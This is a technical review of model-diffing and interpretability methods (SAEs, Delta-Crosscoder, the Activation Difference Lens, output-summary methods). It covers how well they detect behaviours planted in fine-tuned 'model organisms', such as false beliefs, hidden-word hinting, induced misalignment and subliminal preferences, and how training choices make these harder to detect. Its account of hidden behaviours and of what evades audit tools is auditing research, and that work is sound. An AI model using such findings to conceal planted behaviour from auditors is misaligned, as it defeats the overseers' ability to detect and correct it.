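A dictionary feature can point in exactly the right direction and still fail to detect its concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy model to compress 32 concepts into eight dimensions. It dropped the ten least important concepts and represented the other 22. Bal then trained a good SAE, with four active features per input, and a deliberately poor one, with 13. A concept counted as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and at least one decoder vector was 0.90 or higher.

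To test each match causally, Bal presented the concept alone, set the matched feature to zero and calculated

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{fall in the concept's own output}}{\text{average absolute change in the other outputs}}.$$

In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features had a specificity of exactly zero because they were never active on 500 inputs that contained the concept. Bal's abstract describes these as 77% of the features that passed the recovery threshold, but only one of the 17 had passed it, and the other 16 were poor matches from the start. A second run, which controlled the computation more strictly, gives a fairer result.

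| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but the matched feature is never active | 2 | 3 |
| Median specificity of ablation | 134 | 68 |
| Median specificity of steering | 38 | 17 |

The five inactive features were all close geometric matches, with cosine similarities of at least 0.986. In the good SAE, the inactivity was caused by superposition. The toy model had stored concepts 1 and 8 in opposite directions along the same line, and the SAE had learned one feature for that line. The feature was active on every input with concept 1, but for concept 8 the encoder computed a negative value and set it to zero. Ablating the feature therefore had no effect on concept 8, although subtracting its decoder vector could still produce that concept. Across five such pairs, steering was highly specific, while ablation had no effect.

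The same geometry caused an error in Bal's own code. The first version of the steering test always added the matched decoder vector, even when it pointed away from the concept. On a test model, adding the vector lowered the concept's output from zero to −0.82. The model's final step sets negative outputs to zero, so the measured effect was 0.0. Subtracting the vector would have raised the output to 0.82. Bal's automatic tests detected the error, and the corrected code requires the sign of every match.

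This mistake would be easy to make with a difference SAE, because fine-tuning can weaken a concept as well as strengthen it. A researcher should steer in both directions and report, with every ablation result, how often the feature was active when the concept was present. It is still unclear how often matched features stay inactive in real language models. Bal tried 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and recovered seven, and the feature for one of those seven was never active.

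### Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms

Toy models leave out most of what makes language models difficult, so the main evidence on model diffing comes from model organisms. Many of these are narrow fine-tunes, which ordinary crosscoders handle badly. The design in *Delta-Crosscoder* sets aside 20% of the dictionary for shared features and leaves the rest to represent differences. If $R$ is this remaining 80%, the training objective gains the term

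$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \Delta h - \sum_{j \in R} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right) \Big\rVert^2,$$

where $\Delta h$ is the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation. Shared features do not appear in the sum, so they cannot help to predict the difference. As in the earlier design with designated shared features, they can be active more often than the others.

The training text also emphasised differences between the two models. It included 200,000 prompts, half with responses from the base model and half with responses from the fine-tuned model, and both models processed all of them. These made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The rest was web text, ordinary conversations and, where available, the fine-tuning data.

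The new loss term's contribution is uncertain. The ordinary reconstruction loss already gives errors in the difference a weight of one half. If each shared feature has a single decoder vector for both models, as in the design that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed, the new term penalises the same errors again. Its weight is 0.005, so according to the formula it increases the weight on these errors by only 1%. The team found that the term dominated training at larger weights, which suggests that the code scales the terms differently. Their two ablation studies varied the training data and the dictionary size but kept the term, so the reserved features or the paired responses may account for much of the improvement.

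For each organism, the team ranked the non-shared features by relative decoder norm and tested the top three. The formula printed in the paper would give high values to features specific to the base model, but the results make sense only if high values mark features specific to the fine-tuned model. The team steered the fine-tuned model with each feature on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?", at ten strengths from −200 to 200. They repeated this on the base model, which in most cases was a chat model. They also read the texts on which each feature was most active.

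| Organisms | Number | Main result of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama trained on false facts about cake baking or a Kansas referendum | 2 | The base model accepted false claims that it normally rejects |
| Gemma 2 9B trained to hint at the word "gold" without saying it | 1 | The model gave riddle-like hints but did not reveal the word |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each trained on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports | 6 | Misalignment rose in the base models and fell, less strongly, in the fine-tuned ones |
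| Qwen2.5 7B trained on number sequences that make it prefer cats | 1 | Effects on unrelated prompts were weak and inconsistent |

The false-fact results are the most convincing. The base model correctly rejected the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F for a cake, but accepted it when the researchers added the feature. A random disturbance is unlikely to produce such a specific error. With the medical organisms, steering often led to risky financial suggestions or general harm instead of bad medical advice, so "harmful advice" would be a better label than "bad medicine". A second feature in the misaligned models was related to refusal, and changing it could also make the models refuse harmless requests.

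The cat organism is an example of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. Adding the recovered feature to the base model made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. Under negative steering, the fine-tuned model stopped choosing cats when asked directly for its favourite animal. The examples that activated the feature most strongly contained both cats and number patterns like those in the training data. This is some evidence that the feature is linked to the planted preference, though the feature is less specific.

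The team counted all ten organisms as recovered. A BatchTopK crosscoder with designated shared features recovered six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders recovered four or five. For the version with 200 active features, the paper lists five successes in one place (three Qwen misalignment models, the word game and the cat preference) but reports four out of ten in another. The lead over the six-organism baseline is narrower than it looks, because three of that baseline's four failures were versions of the same Llama model trained on similar kinds of bad advice. The fourth was the cake model. The paper gives no numerical threshold for a recovery, so counting the weak cat result as a success was a matter of judgement.

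In reporting a rate of zero "method-level false positives", the paper counts only failures to recover an organism, which are misses. Several proposed features failed the causal test, which would make them false positives. In the paper's accounts of individual organisms, usually one or two of the three candidates have a clear role, so between one third and two thirds of candidates would be ineffective. That share may be acceptable when there are only three candidates to check.

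The controls are also limited. The paper reports no steering along random directions. Its only comparison is with lower-ranked features, which it says consistently failed to change behaviour, but it gives neither the number of features nor a rate. For misalignment, Vetter and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because random features almost never misaligned the same two chat models, though they limited incoherence to 10%. Controls matter more for refusal, since any disturbance may trigger it.

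When the team retrained the crosscoder without the fine-tuning data, steering with the main feature for the Kansas organism made the fine-tuned model repeat the false claim even when the steering was negative. The team treats this as a successful replication, but if the feature represented the false belief, negative steering should have weakened the claim, as it did in the main experiment.

### A comparison that should find nothing

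A method designed to find small differences might detect some where none exist. To test this, the team trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared features lay between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that a feature's decoder vectors have the same length in both models. None of the features passed the steering and top-activation tests.

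The result rules out the most basic failure, in which the design produces exclusive features regardless of the data. It also gives a noise floor for the norm, and real candidates may not be far above it. The paper reports the highest norm in the retraining without fine-tuning data as "52.5", presumably a percentage, and calls it comparable to the values in the main experiments. A norm of 0.525 means that the fine-tuned decoder vector is about 11% longer than the base one. On the scale used by Minder and colleagues, the same feature would score about 0.55 and count as shared.

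Such a feature can still represent a real change. The paper reports that a feature's two decoder vectors typically had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. Two vectors of length 1 with that similarity differ by a vector of length

$$\sqrt{1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.2} \approx 1.26,$$

so the feature can contribute a great deal to the predicted difference while its relative norm stays near 0.5. Ranking features by the length of $d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}$ would therefore fit the new loss term better than ranking them by norm. It would also make a more sensitive test on identical models, for which the paper gives norms but no directions.

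Identical copies are the easiest null case because every activation difference is exactly zero, so there are no unrelated shifts to mistake for the behaviour of interest. Real fine-tuning causes many such small shifts. A harder test would compare a model with a version trained on harmless data of the same kind and length, like the benign fine-tunes that Vetter and colleagues used. If a crosscoder has dedicated features, their norms are 0 or 1 by design, so even the test on identical copies has to rely on what those features do under steering.

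### How the training of an organism affects the result

A perfect score on model organisms is weak evidence that a check works if the organisms are unusually easy to interpret. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each. They planted three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each behaviour, they used up to seven training methods and adjusted training until the variants showed the behaviour about equally often. In the main set of submarine models based on OLMo 2, for example, the rate was between 75% and 81%.

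The variants still differed greatly in how easily interpretability tools revealed the behaviour, and a training method that made one behaviour easy to find could make another hard to find. The behaviour was often hardest to find when the team had built it into the model's original preference training instead of adding it in a separate stage at the end. Distillation, in which a fresh model learns from an organism's responses, also made the behaviour harder to find. Using activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, an investigator identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained organisms and 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones.

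SAEs did so poorly that the team left them out of the main results. The team used a public dictionary with 16,384 features for Gemma 3 1B and selected the features, up to 150, whose activation had increased most on prompts unrelated to the planted behaviour. A language model read each feature's label and judged whether it fitted that behaviour. To find out how many labels would fit by chance, the team had the judge for submarines score the Italian-food models and the judge for Italian food score the submarine models. They set the noise floor at the 95th percentile of a distribution fitted to these mismatched scores.

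Only one of 12 variants exceeded its floor. It had 6.2% relevant features, and its floor was 5.7%. The best Italian-food variant reached 7.0%, below its floor of 7.5%. The single success is weak evidence. If no variant contained any signal, each would have a 5% chance of exceeding its floor, and the chance that at least one of 12 independent variants did so would be $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. The floors are also imprecise, because each is calculated from seven scores.

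All five submarine variants exceeded the floor on prompts about military subjects, but an auditor would have to know the subject in advance to choose those prompts. The test used a fixed dictionary that was not trained on the fine-tuned models, with automatic labels, so it does not show that a crosscoder or a difference SAE would fail. Nobody has reported how Delta-Crosscoder performs on these harder organisms. Its ten successes all come from narrow fine-tuning added at the end, which is also easier to interpret with other tools.

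*AuditBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, produced similar results. An AI agent used various tools to try to identify hidden behaviours in target models. SAEs helped little on any type of target model, and the best tools that used only the model's outputs outperformed the tools that read its activations.

### Finding the change without a dictionary

Some of the strongest results on model organisms come from methods that don't use a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes one called the Activation Difference Lens. It averages the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations over 10,000 random web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. Researchers steer the model with this average. They also insert it into a prompt whose pattern leads the model to repeat words, and record which words the model produces.

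The team gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 organisms had learned. With five further questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject or behaviour in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The lens was less effective at revealing details. The agent with the activation differences reached one of the top two grades on a five-point scale for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

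To check that the average difference affects the model, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along it with the base model's. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the edited activation is

$$h' = h^{\text{ft}} - \left(u \cdot (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}})\right) u.$$

This made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. It made the Qwen and Llama models slightly better on ordinary text, which supports the team's view that the direction is a form of overfitting. Because random vectors are weak controls, the team used the difference between the base model's activations at two random positions in chat text as a control. The same kind of control would suit a crosscoder feature.

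Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the lens when a language model graded the evidence from each. Scores were similar for false facts and misalignment, both were perfect on the word game, and the lens was better on the cat preference. The comparison is rough because it uses the best published scores for the lens, which came from an agent that could question the models. It still suggests that Delta-Crosscoder did not find changes that the lens, a simple average, had missed.

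The lens also works only under narrow conditions. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the signal considerably, and with equal amounts the agents on average failed to identify even the general subject. Chat training left little or no trace. Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing had a less consistent effect. In eight comparisons at equal proportions, the accuracy of activation oracles fell clearly in two, rose clearly in two and hardly changed in four. They had matched how strongly the organisms showed the behaviour. In the earlier experiments, mixing also weakened the false beliefs, most of all in Llama, so the signal may have weakened partly because the models learned less.

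Kempf and colleagues also needed no dictionary for their language-model summaries of how two models' responses differ. They collected responses to 1,000 real user prompts and grouped similar differences into hypotheses. The SAE method they compared this with does not use the internals of the two models either. It passes their responses through a third model with an SAE and looks for features that are active more often on one model's text. They tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts with two measures:

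$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{pairs where the behaviour appears}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs where it points to the right model}}{\text{pairs where the behaviour appears}}.$$

Both methods found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. That hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, so the perfect score was based on only about 17 responses. Only the language-model method detected that fine-tuning had shortened the model's answers from about 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method tended to describe details of wording. When a new version of Google's Gemini used more tables, the language-model method identified the increase in tables, while the SAE method identified an increase in the characters used to draw them.

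### What a validated feature adds

If a summary of outputs or an average difference has already revealed a change, finding a matching feature adds little to its detection, but it can help show when the change occurs. Shifts present nearly everywhere dominate an average over random text. A change of length 5 on one token in 1,000 moves the average by only 0.005, and a change that depends on a trigger does not appear at all unless the text contains the trigger. A feature has a separate activation on every token, so it can show which inputs set off the behaviour, as the best difference feature did for the planted flaw in Kumar's experiment.

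Features can also separate changes that an average combines. In the misalignment organisms, Delta-Crosscoder found different features for harmful advice and refusal, and a researcher can steer each one separately. With a dictionary of about 114,000 features instead of 18,000, it found around six related features for different kinds of harmful behaviour. This finer division is useful only if the features have different effects, because otherwise the larger dictionary has just split one direction into several.

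A researcher can also steer the base model with a validated feature to test whether it could already produce the behaviour, but the average activation difference between the two models would serve for that too. To compare the two directions, a researcher would scale them to the same length, apply them to the same prompts, and measure both the target effect and the damage. Delta-Crosscoder compared how well a grader could guess the training from each method's evidence, which does not show whether the feature is better for controlling the behaviour.

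Access to a model's internals matters most when the change does not show in its outputs. Kempf and colleagues tested one such case, a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female. Neither of their methods found the assumption, because the model never stated it in its responses to the test prompts. They suggest that such access might have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this.
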